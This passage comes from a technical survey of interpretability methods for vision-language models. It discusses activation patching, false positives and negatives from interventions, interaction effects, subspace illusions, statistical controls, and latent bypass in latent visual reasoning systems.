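The large figures are little evidence about the chosen layer, because replacing every state at any other layer would give the same result. Each layer computes its output from the states that the previous layer produced, so once every state at one layer comes from the yellow-banana run, the rest of the network repeats that run and the first word of the answer must be the same. The 60% to 84% is therefore roughly the share of examples in which the model says "blue" for the blue banana and "yellow" for the yellow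 one, which swapping the two images would also have shown. The donor was always the image with the usual colour, so there was no reason to expect answers to change from "yellow" to "blue". Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found no such changes in 900 trials, but this doesn't support their inference that the effect runs in one direction.

The split between positions is more informative, because it shows that the colour that determines the answer is still in the image positions at the chosen layer. In Qwen2-VL-7B, patching the image positions alone produced 57 of the 82 changes, patching the text positions alone produced none, and the other 25 required patching both. The result for the last position is also specific to the layer. The model predicts the next word from that position's final state, so patching it at the end of the network would always reproduce the donor's answer. A null result at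 a middle layer means only that the information had not yet reached the last position, or that later layers could retrieve it again.

Salazar's group used patching, mainly on Qwen3-VL-4B, to find out which route the information takes. They kept the question the same but replaced the states of its words, at every layer, with those from a run with a different image, so the image positions supported one answer and the words another. In a second test, they replaced the image with noise, so only the words carried information about the original picture. The table gives the results on photographs, in percent.

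| Task | Answers that follow the words when the image disagrees | Correct answers from the words when the image is noise |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 3.3 | 81.9 |
| How two objects are arranged | 91.4 | 94.9 |
| Where an object is in the picture | 89.9 | 95.8 |

For questions about arrangement, the image's information moves to the question's words in the middle layers, after which patching the image positions has no effect. For questions about naming an object, patching the words has no effect at any layer, which the team takes as evidence that the model normally uses the direct route from the image to the last position. The words still contain enough information to name the object 82% of the time when the image can't provide conflicting information. Because of the redundancy described above, patching the words while leaving the image in place doesn't reveal this.

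The route also depends on the images and the prompt. When the images showed simple coloured shapes instead of photographs, the model located objects by the direct route. When the prompt for naming an object included a list of options, the text positions began to affect the answer. Nooralahzadeh's null result for text positions is consistent with this, because naming a colour in answer to an open question resembles naming an object.

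The paired test shows which route determines the answer when the two conflict. Salazar's group describe it as measuring which route a model normally uses, but it measures that less directly, because the two routes agree in a normal run. Their probability scale can also make a weaker contribution hard to see. Suppose the clean run has a logit difference of +8 and a patch moves the difference from −8 to −3. The recovery score would be 0.31, but the probability of the donor's answer would rise only from about 0% to 5%.

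Recovery score and accuracy can differ widely. In one experiment, which involved locating coloured shapes from the words alone, the recovery score was only 0.08 but accuracy was 100%. The model gave most of the probability to words like "center", but accuracy was measured over only the four permitted answers, and the correct one always ranked first among them.

Patching could also distinguish these two routes in a cross-attention model, because the update $u_\ell$ has separate rows for the question's words and for the last position. An experimenter could copy A's rows for the question at every cross-attention layer and keep B's rows for the last position, then do the reverse. If the answer matched the source of the question's rows, the model would be using information added earlier at the question's words. Patching only the last position could miss such a model's use of its context entirely.

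### Encoding the image and choosing to use it

If a model gives the wrong answer about an image, the language model may never have received the information, or it may have received it and not used it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, tried to separate these explanations in inline models. Using only normal photographs, they trained a decoder to redraw the input image from the last-layer hidden states at the image's positions. They then gave the models pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs. People counted the altered number in 93% to 98% of the redrawn images, but the models themselves almost never gave that number.

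The last layer's image states clearly contain the number of legs, but no later layer remains in which the answer's position could read them. Nooralahzadeh's group offer better evidence. From a tenth of the way through the network, their probes could detect an object's colour about equally well whether or not the model named it correctly. Information present that early could still affect the answer, so the errors in naming the colour probably don't come from a failure to encode it.

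Li's group then built WhatIfVis, a set of 3,049 images that contradict common knowledge, such as the Eiffel Tower in a desert. The model gets each question twice, once with an instruction to consider only the image and once with an instruction to ignore it, and passes only if it prefers the right answer both times. Six models passed 14.7% of the time on average, and 43.4% when a sentence stated the same false fact instead of an image. The models ignored images and sentences about equally well, at 69% and 70%, but they followed sentences 74% of the time and images only 46%.

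To find where a model selects between the image and the knowledge stored in its weights, the team ran it once with an instruction to use each source and copied attention outputs at the last position from one run to the other. The original models followed both instructions too rarely for this test, so the team first fine-tuned them to do so. In all six models, copying the outputs in a band of layers could switch which source the model used. In Qwen3.5-9B, which has 32 layers, the band covered layers 13 to 18 in one direction and 14 to 21 in the other.

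The last position works well here because both runs have the same image, so the patch transfers the effect of the instruction. A patched state that carried only "use the image" could make the model say "desert" without containing anything about deserts. The band shows where a fine-tuned model selects which source to follow, and the content of the image may reach the answer elsewhere.

Li and colleagues also learned a single direction in the hidden states that controls this choice. Setting the hidden states' value along that direction, with no instruction in the prompt, raised the original models' pass rate from 14.7% to 37.7%. Using a random direction instead lowered it to 5.9%. The models therefore had image information that they could use but often didn't, although the learned direction may work through a mechanism they don't normally use.

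An experimenter could use the same pair of instructions in a cross-attention model, keeping the image fixed and copying the cross-attention updates at the last position from the "consider" run to the "ignore" run. If the answer changed, the instruction would be affecting what those layers take from the context. If it didn't, the instruction might act on the question's words or in later layers, after the context had entered the text.

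## How interventions can mislead

An intervention gives a false positive when it changes the answers of a model that doesn't use its context, and a false negative when it doesn't change the answers of a model that does use it. The main studies of these errors used text-only language models with no latent context. The errors come from how interventions act on hidden states, so they can also occur in cross-attention models, but the effect sizes measured in those studies don't apply there.

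### Off-distribution inputs

An off-distribution input, one unlike the inputs a model was trained on, can change the answer by disrupting the model's computation, regardless of what content the intervention removed. In the model that read another model's cache, replacing the cache with matched noise falsely suggested that the model used information specific to the question. The model did almost as well with another question's cache as with the right one.

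Using real activations reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric reason. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. A patch that combines the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Given enough pairs, patching also produces points outside almost any other shape, except a box aligned with the axes. The paper also examines three common intervention methods on real models, all of which moved activations away from their natural distribution.

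Patching a single cross-attention layer mixes information from two contexts. If the experimenter copies one layer's update from a run with X-ray A into a run with X-ray B, the hidden states combine findings from two patients in a way that no single X-ray would. Swapping the context vectors avoids this, because every layer then attends to the same real X-ray.

Some departures from natural activations are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the changed direction by zero, for example, the change has no effect there. A departure is harmful when the patch activates a pathway that natural inputs leave inactive, because the model may then give the expected answer for the wrong reason. For methods that learn which directions to copy, Grant's group added a training term that keeps the altered activations close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the departure without making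 the intervention less accurate. A plain swap or patch has nothing to train, so the best remedy is a control that disturbs the model just as much but has the wrong content.

Patching in random numbers or zeros can change how we should interpret a successful patch. In *Selection-Aware Diagnostics for Chain-of-Thought Answer Hijacking*, Tai (2026) added misleading text, either wrongly solved examples or a distracting riddle, to maths problems and kept the problems where this turned a right answer into a wrong one. Tai then replaced the hidden state at one layer, for the first generated token only, with the state from the same problem without the misleading text. This often restored the right answer. On its own, that result suggests that the clean state carried the correct computation. As controls, Tai also replaced the hidden state with random numbers of the same scale and with zeros. The table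 shows on how many problems each replacement restored the right answer.

| Model and misleading text | Problems | Clean state | Random | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, solved examples | 15 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Llama3-8B, riddle | 60 | 23 | 28 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, riddle | 31 | 19 | 12 | 5 |
| Llama3-8B, solved examples | 30 | 19 | 7 | 11 |

In the top two rows, the clean state did no better than noise. The models could already solve these problems, so any disturbance that broke the misleading text's influence may have been enough. In the bottom row, the clean state was 40 points ahead of noise, with a 95% interval from 17 to 60, so its content mattered there. A patch between two X-rays needs the same check. If copying A's update changes "no" to "yes", the experimenter should test whether noise of the same scale at the same layer does too.

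### Compensation

The survey *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes tests that remove one input token at a time. It gives the usual inference that a token has no influence if removing it doesn't change the probability of the output. That inference fails whenever the model has another way to reach the same answer. The survey's account of the architecture explains why this is common. A simplified network with two attention layers has four paths from input to output, because information can go through each layer or around it. Blocking one layer still leaves two of those paths open.

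The other route may have been active all along, as when the question already implies what the X-ray shows. Or a later component may change its behaviour when something is removed. Researchers know the second case best from GPT-2 small, an early text-only model, completing sentences like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to". Several attention heads copy the right name, "Mary", to the end of the sentence. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured how the other heads' effects change when these are knocked out. Knocking out one backup head lowered the logit difference between the two names by 0.05 in the intact model, and by 0.31 once the main name-copying heads had been knocked out. Another head reduced the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model but increased it by 0.24 after the same knockout.

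The remedy is to close all the routes together. In pure cross-attention, swapping the context vectors affects every added layer, so a null result from a swap is much stronger evidence than one from blocking a single layer. To close the text route as well, the test needs questions that the model can't answer from the text alone, like the lookup pairs in the experiments on messages between diffusion models.

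### Interaction effects

Compensation is one case of a wider problem, which is that a component's effect depends on the state of the other components. Vaidvanathan and colleagues derive how much of a measured effect comes from this dependence. Let $Y(A)$ be the logit difference in the run with X-ray A, and $Y(B)$ the logit difference with X-ray B. Write $Y(A, \ell{=}B)$ for the run with A in which layer $\ell$'s update comes from B, and $Y(B, \ell{=}A)$ for the reverse. The effect of damaging the layer is $D = Y(A) - Y(A, \ell{=}B)$, and the effect of restoring it is $R = Y(B, \ell{=}A) - Y(B)$. Subtracting one from the other gives

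$$D - R = Y(A) - Y(A, \ell{=}B) - Y(B, \ell{=}A) + Y(B) = I$$

so $D = R + I$. The interaction $I$ is zero if the layer contributes the same amount whatever the rest of the model is doing. Otherwise, an experimenter who damages a layer and credits it with $D$ has included an effect that depends on the other layers.

Damaging two layers together adds another term:

$$Y(A) - Y(A, \text{both}{=}B) = D_1 + D_2 + X_{12}$$

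Here $X_{12}$ is the part of the joint effect that neither single-layer test can detect. The table gives values for the two cases from the previous section, using a hypothetical model with only two cross-attention layers and a logit difference of +4 with A and −2 with B. In one case, both layers supply the same finding. In the other, each layer supplies half of the evidence, and the answer needs both halves.

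| Quantity | Same finding in both layers | Half in each layer |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, one layer damaged | +4 | −2 |
| Logit difference, both damaged | −2 | −2 |
| $D$ for each layer | 0 | 6 |
| $R$ for each layer | 6 | 0 |
| $I$ for each layer | −6 | +6 |
| $X_{12}$ | +6 | −6 |

When two layers are redundant, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both destroys the answer. The whole effect of 6 is in the interaction term $X_{12}$, so removing one layer at a time would make both look unimportant. When the evidence is split between the layers, removing either one produces the full effect of 6, so the single-layer effects add up to twice the real total.

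The interaction takes both signs in real models. In GPT-2 small, the head with the largest restoring effect on the name task had $R = 2.58$ but $D = 0.29$, so it ranked only twelfth by damage. The interaction can also make a larger intervention do less damage. Replacing the activations of all 144 attention heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while replacing only the 26 heads that earlier research had identified as doing the task lowered it by 4.75. The other 118 heads normally help with the task, but they push the output towards the wrong name when those 26 are replaced.

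Interactions tend to be smaller when the two inputs are similar. When the prompts differed only in where each name appeared, ranking GPT-2's heads by $D$ and by $R$ gave nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.92). When the corrupted prompt repeated no name, the correlation fell to 0.51. A closely matched donor therefore makes single-layer results easier to interpret, but it hides components that handle whatever the two inputs share. With the similar prompts, ranking by damage missed four heads that help detect a repeated name.

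Vaidvanathan's group also prove an upper bound on the size of the interaction, but it doesn't carry over directly to cross-attention. The proof assumes that later layers receive information only through the hidden states, whereas in a cross-attention model they also attend to the context. At the first added layer, the rest of the hidden state is the same for A and B, so the bound would be zero, yet the interaction in the redundant example is −6. The identity $D = R + I$ still holds for any model because it is plain subtraction.

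An experimenter can guard against interactions by patching in both directions and by blocking layers in groups. The eight cross-attention layers of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B form 28 pairs and only 256 combinations in all, so testing every combination is feasible. The 20 cross-attention layers of the 90B version form 190 pairs but more than a million combinations. Testing only pairs can miss redundancy, because if three layers supply the same finding, removing any two changes nothing.

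### The subspace illusion

Researchers often copy only part of an activation, its component along a single direction, hoping to find where a model represents one fact. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the answer through a pathway that is inactive in normal runs. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the activations in two runs and $v$ is a direction of length one, the patched activation is

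$$h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

Their toy network takes a number $x$, computes the three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs zero times the first, plus twice the second, plus the third. The output is therefore $x$, and it comes entirely from the third value. The first value equals the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always zero.

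If we now run the network on 1 and patch in the run on 5 along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, the hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The output changes because, under this patch, the difference between the runs in the disconnected value activates the dormant one. The third value stays at 1, so the patch has not transferred the input, although it seems to have.

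Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the name task. They used an optimiser to search for a direction that, when patched, would make the model prefer the wrong name. They ran one search in the feed-forward step of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little, and another in the hidden state after that layer. In the table, a loss of 100% means that, on average, the model no longer prefers either name.

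| What they copied | Logit difference lost | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| One feed-forward direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One hidden-state direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying one direction of the feed-forward activation had a much larger effect than copying the whole activation, but most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that can't affect the output by itself. The hidden-state direction didn't have this problem. The team also found illusory directions after replacing the feed-forward weights with random numbers, so a search can find a direction that seems to work even when the layer has learned nothing.

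In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed the search method, and they regard these directions as facts about how networks represent information. They also read a flip rate of 4.2% as a failure to find anything. A fractional logit score can change a lot while behaviour stays the same. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer does not change. Makelov's group had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually contribute to a task, so three components that each removed half of the difference would reliably change the answer.

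Another of the reply's objections is that, in a second experiment on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov's group trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. This is a good objection, because a direction found that way might encode only that one answer. Testing on separate examples would fix this.

Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the disconnected part would make even the toy network's third value fail the check, though everyone agrees that value is genuine. They calculate that the patch from 5 into 1 would then output only 1.8. But they don't rescale what remains to length one, as a patch requires, and doing so brings the output back to 5. The illusory direction also gives 5 after the same removal and rescaling, because in a network with a single output, what remains always points the same way. The toy network therefore can't show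 whether the check works.

Makelov and colleagues concede that a different choice of coordinates would make their illusory direction look like the real one, so calling it illusory depends on treating components such as feed-forward layers as natural units. Either way, a pathway that is inactive in every normal run is poor evidence about what the model normally uses.

The same thing could happen with latent context. Suppose the X-rays in a dataset differ only along directions that the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ multiply by zero. The cross-attention layer then computes the same keys and values for every X-ray, so swapping them never changes the answer. But someone who searched the context vectors for a direction that flips the answer could still find one, by combining a direction that the matrices multiply by zero with one that they don't. Experimenters who patch along a direction should therefore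 also swap the whole context. If the patch changes the answer but the swap doesn't, they should suspect a dormant pathway, although two real effects that cancel would give the same result.

### Matched controls for a patch

Even a patch that copies a whole activation through a normal pathway may transfer something other than the content of interest. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested this on attention heads in three text-only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One case was a set of heads that Qwen2.5-7B uses to add and subtract clock times. Removing these heads damaged the model's answers, mostly on this task. A probe could decode task information from them, and restoring the leading head's normal activation while the model processed the prompt repaired 82% of the damage.

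Quirke then copied that head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, and the log-probability of the donor's answer rose by 1.209. It rose by 1.338 when the donor prompt asked for the same operation as the recipient. The patch had moved something broad about the prompt, and there was no sign that it had moved addition in particular, although the first result alone looks like a transfer of the operation.

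The main results cover eight heads or sets of heads that had passed the three easier tests, none of which transferred the requested computation. Three had broad effects that the controls matched, and the other five had almost no effect or a negative one. In a separate experiment, Quirke added a direction associated with picking an item from an ordered list. This raised the log-probability of the donor's answer by 0.222, but controls with the same answer and a different computation changed it by a similar amount. No answer changed on the hardest examples.

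In a cross-attention model, a donor with the same answer as the recipient can serve as a control. Suppose the recipient shows no fluid around the lungs. If patching makes "yes" more likely by the same amount whether or not the donor shows fluid, the patch has affected the answer without transferring the finding.

### Flips and sample size

All these comparisons depend on how the experimenter measures a change, and average accuracy is often too coarse. On a benchmark of 191 questions, one question is worth 0.52 points. Suppose a model gets 120 of them right with its own context and 120 right after a swap:

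| | Right after the swap | Wrong after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong before | 20 | 51 |

Accuracy is 62.8% both times, but at least 40 answers changed, or 21% of the total. Of these, 20 went from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. Some of the 51 questions that stayed wrong may also have received different wrong answers. McNemar's test, the usual significance test for paired results, shows no significant difference because the losses and gains are equal. It can't show that the swap had no effect, because it tests only the net change.

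If the model samples its answers at random, some will flip between two identical runs, so the experimenter has to measure this baseline rate. The experimenter can then use same-answer donors to measure how many of the remaining flips come from general disturbance.

Flip counts miss shifts in probability that leave the top answer in place, so it helps to compare the full output distributions on each question as well. For long answers, both runs should receive the same preceding words, because otherwise one changed word alters everything after it. The objection by Wu and colleagues applies here in reverse, because a shift in probability may never change the model's answer. Reporting both flip counts and differences between distributions avoids either mistake.

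Small benchmarks also leave wide margins of error. When $b$ answers go from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right among $n$ questions, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about $\sqrt{b + c}/n$ if $b$ and $c$ are close. In the example it is $\sqrt{40}/191$, or 3.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from −6.5 to +6.5 points. At the same rate of flips, narrowing the interval to ±2 points would take about 2,000 questions.

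### Equivalence margins and positive controls

"No significant difference" means that the data are compatible with no effect, but also with every other value in the confidence interval. In Tai's riddle test on Qwen2.5-7B, the clean state restored 19 of 31 answers and noise restored 12. The gap is 23 percentage points, but the two confidence intervals overlap, so Tai classifies the case as showing no detected advantage for the clean state. Tai states explicitly that this label is not a test of equivalence, and 31 problems are far too few to prove that content didn't matter.

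To support a claim of no meaningful effect, the experimenter chooses an equivalence margin before the test. This margin is the largest effect that would still count as negligible, and the claim holds only if the whole confidence interval lies inside it. With 191 questions and 40 flips, the interval would extend 6.5 points on either side of the estimate. That is too wide for a margin of 3 points, so the result would be inconclusive.

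The margin also has to be small compared with the effect being tested. In Tai's riddle test on Llama3-8B, the clean state did 8.3 points worse than noise, with an interval from −21.7 to +5.0, which lies inside a margin of 25 points. But the clean state restored only 38% of the answers, so a 25-point advantage over noise would have been about two-thirds of its effect. The interval is more useful here because it rules out an advantage of more than 5 points.

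Quirke reports a null result with a clearer bound. In expressions of the form $(a \pm b) \times c$, a direction in Qwen's hidden states distinguished plus from minus almost perfectly. Adding it to the hidden states produced the other operation's answer in none of 32 trials in either direction (plus to minus or minus to plus), though the evidence is weaker for one of these, where the intervention barely disturbed the model. The 95% upper limit on the true rate is 10.9%. This excludes the 30% effect that Quirke had chosen in advance to look for, but an effect below 10.9% remains possible. By the same calculation, no flips among 191 questions would put the upper limit at 1.9%.

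Average accuracy can stay within a margin even when answers flip, because changes from right to wrong can offset changes from wrong to right. A claim that a model ignores its context should therefore rest on an upper bound on the flip rate or the donor-following rate.

A null result also means little unless the test can detect use of the context when it occurs. A positive control for this has to match the case under test closely, as Quirke's experiments show. A task vector that other researchers had shown to be reusable raised Qwen's success on a comparison task from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the task open. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite, the same vector had no effect. The prompts in the attention-head experiments also conflicted with the intervention, so this control can't show that those experiments would have detected a transferable computation. Quirke also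 trained a small network three times on addition and subtraction, and only one run produced a compact internal state that could override the instruction in the prompt. In that network, the intervention succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the best random control.

For cross-attention, a good positive control would be a model that has the same added layers but is guaranteed to need the context, for instance because it was trained with part of the text masked. The experimenter would run the same swap on both models, with the same number of test questions. If the control lost 40 points of accuracy and the interval for the tested model excluded a loss of more than 4, the tested model's accuracy would depend on the right context at most a tenth as much as the control's. If the control lost no accuracy either, the swap would be too weak to support any conclusion about the tested model.

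## Why models bypass context that repeats what they already have

A good positive control needs context that the model can't do without, and most training data doesn't supply it. The clearest example is latent visual reasoning, the approach used by the models in earlier sections that generate latent vectors inline before they answer. The vectors are supposed to act as a mental picture, such as a close-up of one part of a photograph, but the model still has access to the original image.

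For injected latents to contribute to the answer, the input has to affect the latents, and the latents have to affect the answer. If the input doesn't affect them, every question produces much the same latents, and if the model ignores them, its answer is the same whatever they contain.

### Testing the two links

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, tested both links in Monet, LVR and Mirage. For the first link, they ran Monet and LVR on 100 questions from five benchmarks, and Mirage on planning puzzles. They compared the latents at the same position across questions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Similarity was high even between different kinds of task, and rose with each further latent. Within a single answer, LVR's latents were nearly identical from the second on, and Monet's from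 about the fifth. The hidden states of ordinary text and image tokens stayed distinct.

The latents clearly have a lot in common, but they may still differ in ways that matter. Suppose each vector has a shared part of length $c$ and an individual part of length $d$, and that all these parts are at right angles to one another. The similarity between two vectors is then

$$\cos = \frac{c^2}{c^2 + d^2}$$

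A similarity of 0.98 leaves the individual part a seventh as long as the shared one, and a later layer could still read it.

To test the second link, the team set every Monet latent to the same vector across all positions and questions. Monet then got one more question right on V\*, a set of 191 questions about small details in large photographs, and lost 1.0 and 0.7 points on two other benchmarks. The final version of Mirage scored 77.0% with its own latents, 77.2% with a fixed vector and 76.2% with matched noise. Its score fell to 35.5% only with values near zero, which made the model repeat itself. The Token Replacement Test found the same contrast between zeros and matched noise.

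Li, Chen and colleagues also tested whether Monet's latents were sufficient on their own. They wrote 30 new questions about the same image regions and gave the model the latents without the image. It did worse than guessing from the text, but with the image it got 23 right. This is weak evidence about what the latents contain, because the sample is small and latents without an image are an unfamiliar input for the model.

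### Four models and their oracle latents

A null result for a model's own latents could mean that the latents are poor or that the model doesn't use good ones. In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations by supplying oracle latents to LVR, Monet, ILVR and LanteRn. These systems learn from examples with a helper image, usually a crop of the region that matters for the question. A second network turns the helper image into oracle latents, and an alignment loss pulls the model's own latents towards them.

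The team replaced the latents with zeros, noise or latents from an unrelated image, or left them out. The table gives accuracy in percent on 3,000 questions from VisCoT, the main source of training data for all of these systems except ILVR. SFT marks a version trained only on worked examples, and RL marks a version that then went through reinforcement learning.

| Model | Own latents | Oracle latents | Best uninformative replacement | Worst uninformative replacement |
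|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILVR | 62 | 63 | 64 | 59 |
| LVR | 73 | 77 | 78 | 73 |
| LanteRn, SFT | 78 | 79 | 80 | 78 |
| LanteRn, RL | 83 | 83 | 82 | 82 |
| Monet, SFT | 76 | 77 | 78 | 41 |
| Monet, RL | 83 | 86 | 85 | 81 |

Every model had at least one uninformative replacement that kept its accuracy within a point of normal or raised it. This is enough to show that the model doesn't need its own latents to reach that accuracy, even if harsher replacements lower it. Picking the best of four scores slightly favours finding no effect, but with 3,000 questions, chance typically moves a score by less than a point. The pattern was the same on V\* and BLINK. Across all 18 combinations of model and benchmark, no model did significantly better with its own latents than with every replacement. V\* and BLINK have only 191 and 265 questions, so their results are weak evidence of no effect, and the VisCoT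 result matters most.

Oracle latents barely helped either. LVR gained four points from them, but it gained five with no latents at all. Poor latents can't fully explain the results for LVR and LanteRn, because both systems received oracle latents as input during training and still got nothing from their content. The Monet result is weaker evidence, since Monet trained on latents it generated itself and the oracle ones may have been unfamiliar.

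Viveiros's group calls this latent bypass. The term is slightly misleading for LVR, because its latents do affect its answers and mostly make them worse. On BLINK, LVR scored 68% with its own latents and 76% with zeros in their place. On GQA, a set of multi-step questions, it scored 78.1% with its own latents and 83.7% with none. With latents from an unrelated image, it scored 70% on BLINK and 76.7% on GQA. These scores are close to those with its own latents, so the harm seems to come from the presence of latents rather than their content.

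Monet's SFT version shows the opposite dependence on form. On GQA it scored 70.2% normally, 69.8% with an unrelated image's latents and only 33.1% with none, so it needs vectors of the usual kind, but they can come from an unrelated image. The only exception to the pattern is BabyVision, a set of visual puzzles, where both versions of Monet did better with their own latents than with any replacement. However, both scored below 38.5%, the score for always choosing the most common option.

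### Latents that repeat the image

A crop contains nothing that the full image lacks, and it loses detail when the encoder compresses it into a few vectors. Viveiros and colleagues suspected that the models learned to ignore their latents because of this redundancy. They tested this by training new versions of LanteRn on three kinds of data.

The first was LanteRn's ordinary data, minus the roughly 30% of questions that a much larger model could answer without the image. For the second, the team masked the relevant region in the input image but made the oracle latents from the intact crop, so only the latents showed what was there. The third was a new task with Tetris-like shapes. The model receives shape A, a rotated copy B, and a third shape C, and has to pick the option that shows C rotated in the same way. The helper image shows the rotation. For each kind of data, they also trained a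 model with uninformative placeholder tokens instead of latents, which gave it the same number of extra positions but none of the helper image's content. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Latents at test time | Ordinary crops | Region masked | Rotated shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 79 | 75 | 86 |
| Model's own | not reported | not reported | 33 |
| From another example | 78 | 61 | 30 |
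| Noise | 79 | 59 | 26 |
| Zeros | 80 | 59 | 25 |
| Separate model trained with placeholders | 79 | 59 | 34 |

With ordinary crops, oracle latents did no better than zeros, and the model trained without any latent content did just as well. With the region masked, oracle latents beat zeros by 16 points. The placeholder model scored 59%, which is the share of these questions a model can answer from the wording and the rest of the image. The LanteRn model fell to the same level without its latents.

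Both modified tasks are positive controls, because the same replacements lower the same system's accuracy once it relies on its latents. The null result with ordinary crops is therefore unlikely to be due to an insensitive test or an architecture that can't read latents.

The training incentive is different in the two controls. An earlier section measured the benefit of looking at an image by the mutual information $I(A; V \mid Q)$. For latents $z$ that follow entirely from the image and the question, the corresponding quantity is

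$$I(A; z \mid Q, V) = 0,$$

because someone who already has the image and the question learns nothing new from $z$. This is as true of the rotated shape as of the crop. An ideal reader could work out the rotation alone, so the latents help only because a real network finds that hard. They save computation. Masking, by contrast, removes information from $V$, and the latents then supply something that no amount of computation could recover.

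For the same reason, mutual information can't diagnose bypass in these systems. *Mental Imagery That Matters* equates collapse with near-zero mutual information between the latents and the answer, given the question, image and earlier text. But if a model computes its latents deterministically from those three inputs, this value is zero even when the answer depends heavily on the latents. An intervention avoids the problem by setting the latents to values the model would not have computed.

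### A poor reader or poor latents

The shape task distinguishes a model that ignores its latents from one that generates poor latents. With its own latents, the model scored 33%, only 12 questions in 400 more than with another example's. The oracle score was 86%, which shows that the model uses latents well but doesn't generate good ones. Someone who ran only the swap would probably conclude, wrongly, that the model ignores its latents.

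With ordinary crops, the reader doesn't use even good context, so better latents can't help that model until it learns to read them differently. The shape model, however, would improve as soon as it generated better latents. *CALR* (2026) makes a similar distinction, requiring both that the answer depend on the latents and that the stage that builds them do the reasoning.

The same comparison works for cross-attention, provided that the oracle vectors are of a kind that the added layers have learned to read.

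The 86% should not be taken as evidence that the model reasons about rotation. In the sample record that Viveiros's group print, the question already includes the rotation ("270° clockwise"), and the helper image's label suggests that the image shows shape C after turning. If so, the oracle latents depict the correct answer, and the model only has to match them to one of four options. This is enough for a positive control, which only needs context that is certain to help the model.

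The model trained on oracle latents also learned to read the solution from them instead of working it out. With zeros in place of the latents, its accuracy fell to 25%, which is chance, while the placeholder model reached 34%.

### Latent collapse

To diagnose the problem with the generated latents, Viveiros's group compared them with the oracle ones. For each of 300 VisCoT questions, they ranked all 300 sets of oracle latents by similarity to the generated set. The matching set ranked first for 0.3% to 3.3% of questions, depending on the model, compared with 0.3% expected by chance. On the shapes, it never ranked first. Latents generated for different VisCoT questions had an average similarity of 0.82 to 0.98. The oracle latents were much more varied in every system except Monet, with average similarities of 0.22 to 0.60.

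This is latent collapse, in which a model generates nearly the same vectors whatever the input. Some of the measures exaggerate it. Almost every generated set was closer to a generated set for an unrelated question than to its own oracle, but shifting all the generated vectors by the same amount would produce that result even if each kept the right details. High similarity doesn't rule out useful latents either, since the oracle latents for the shapes had an average similarity of 0.90 and still supported 86% accuracy. The model's 33% accuracy with its own generated latents is stronger evidence of a generation problem.

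Errors accumulate because the model generates each latent from the ones before it, but this can explain only a little of the mismatch between LVR's latents and the oracle. Giving LVR six correct latents raised the similarity between its seventh latent and the oracle from 0.43 to only 0.48.

More varied latents would not be enough to prevent bypass either. Guo and colleagues found that latents from different examples had an average similarity of 0.68 in their MVH method, compared with 0.96 to 0.97 in ILVR and Monet. Yet replacing the latents changed average accuracy by at most 2.7 points in every version they tested, including MVH.

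### Ordinary tasks without the redundant route

Masking shows that LanteRn can learn to read latents when the image doesn't contain what it needs, but not that latents would help on ordinary tasks, where the image is intact. The masked model was less accurate with oracle latents (75%) than the ordinary model (79%), so depending on them gave it no advantage. Masking also tests only whether the model can read latents, because it couldn't have generated the right ones with the region hidden and the experimenters had to supply them.

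Park, Jung and Kang (2026), in *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary*, removed the redundancy at a different point. They let the model see the whole image while it built its latents, then removed the image and everything computed from it except the latents before the model began its answer. They retrained six existing systems this way, including LVR and Monet. The six scored 35.6% to 39.8% on V\*, while a model with no visual path scored 37.2%, so the retrained systems were effectively answering without the image. Training had not made the latents informative, even though they were the only remaining source of information about the image.

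Park's team also built a model, CVRR, that scored 81.2% under the same rule. Instead of generating new vectors, it takes the hidden states of the question's words after they have attended to the image, and updates them several times while rereading the image. This works because, by an intermediate layer of the pretrained model, the words' states already carry nearly all the visual information that the model uses. At that layer, accuracy was 75.4% with the words' states alone, 75.9% with the image's states included, and 35.6% when the words had been processed without the image. Latents that a model generates afterwards therefore repeat information from the words' states as well as from the image.

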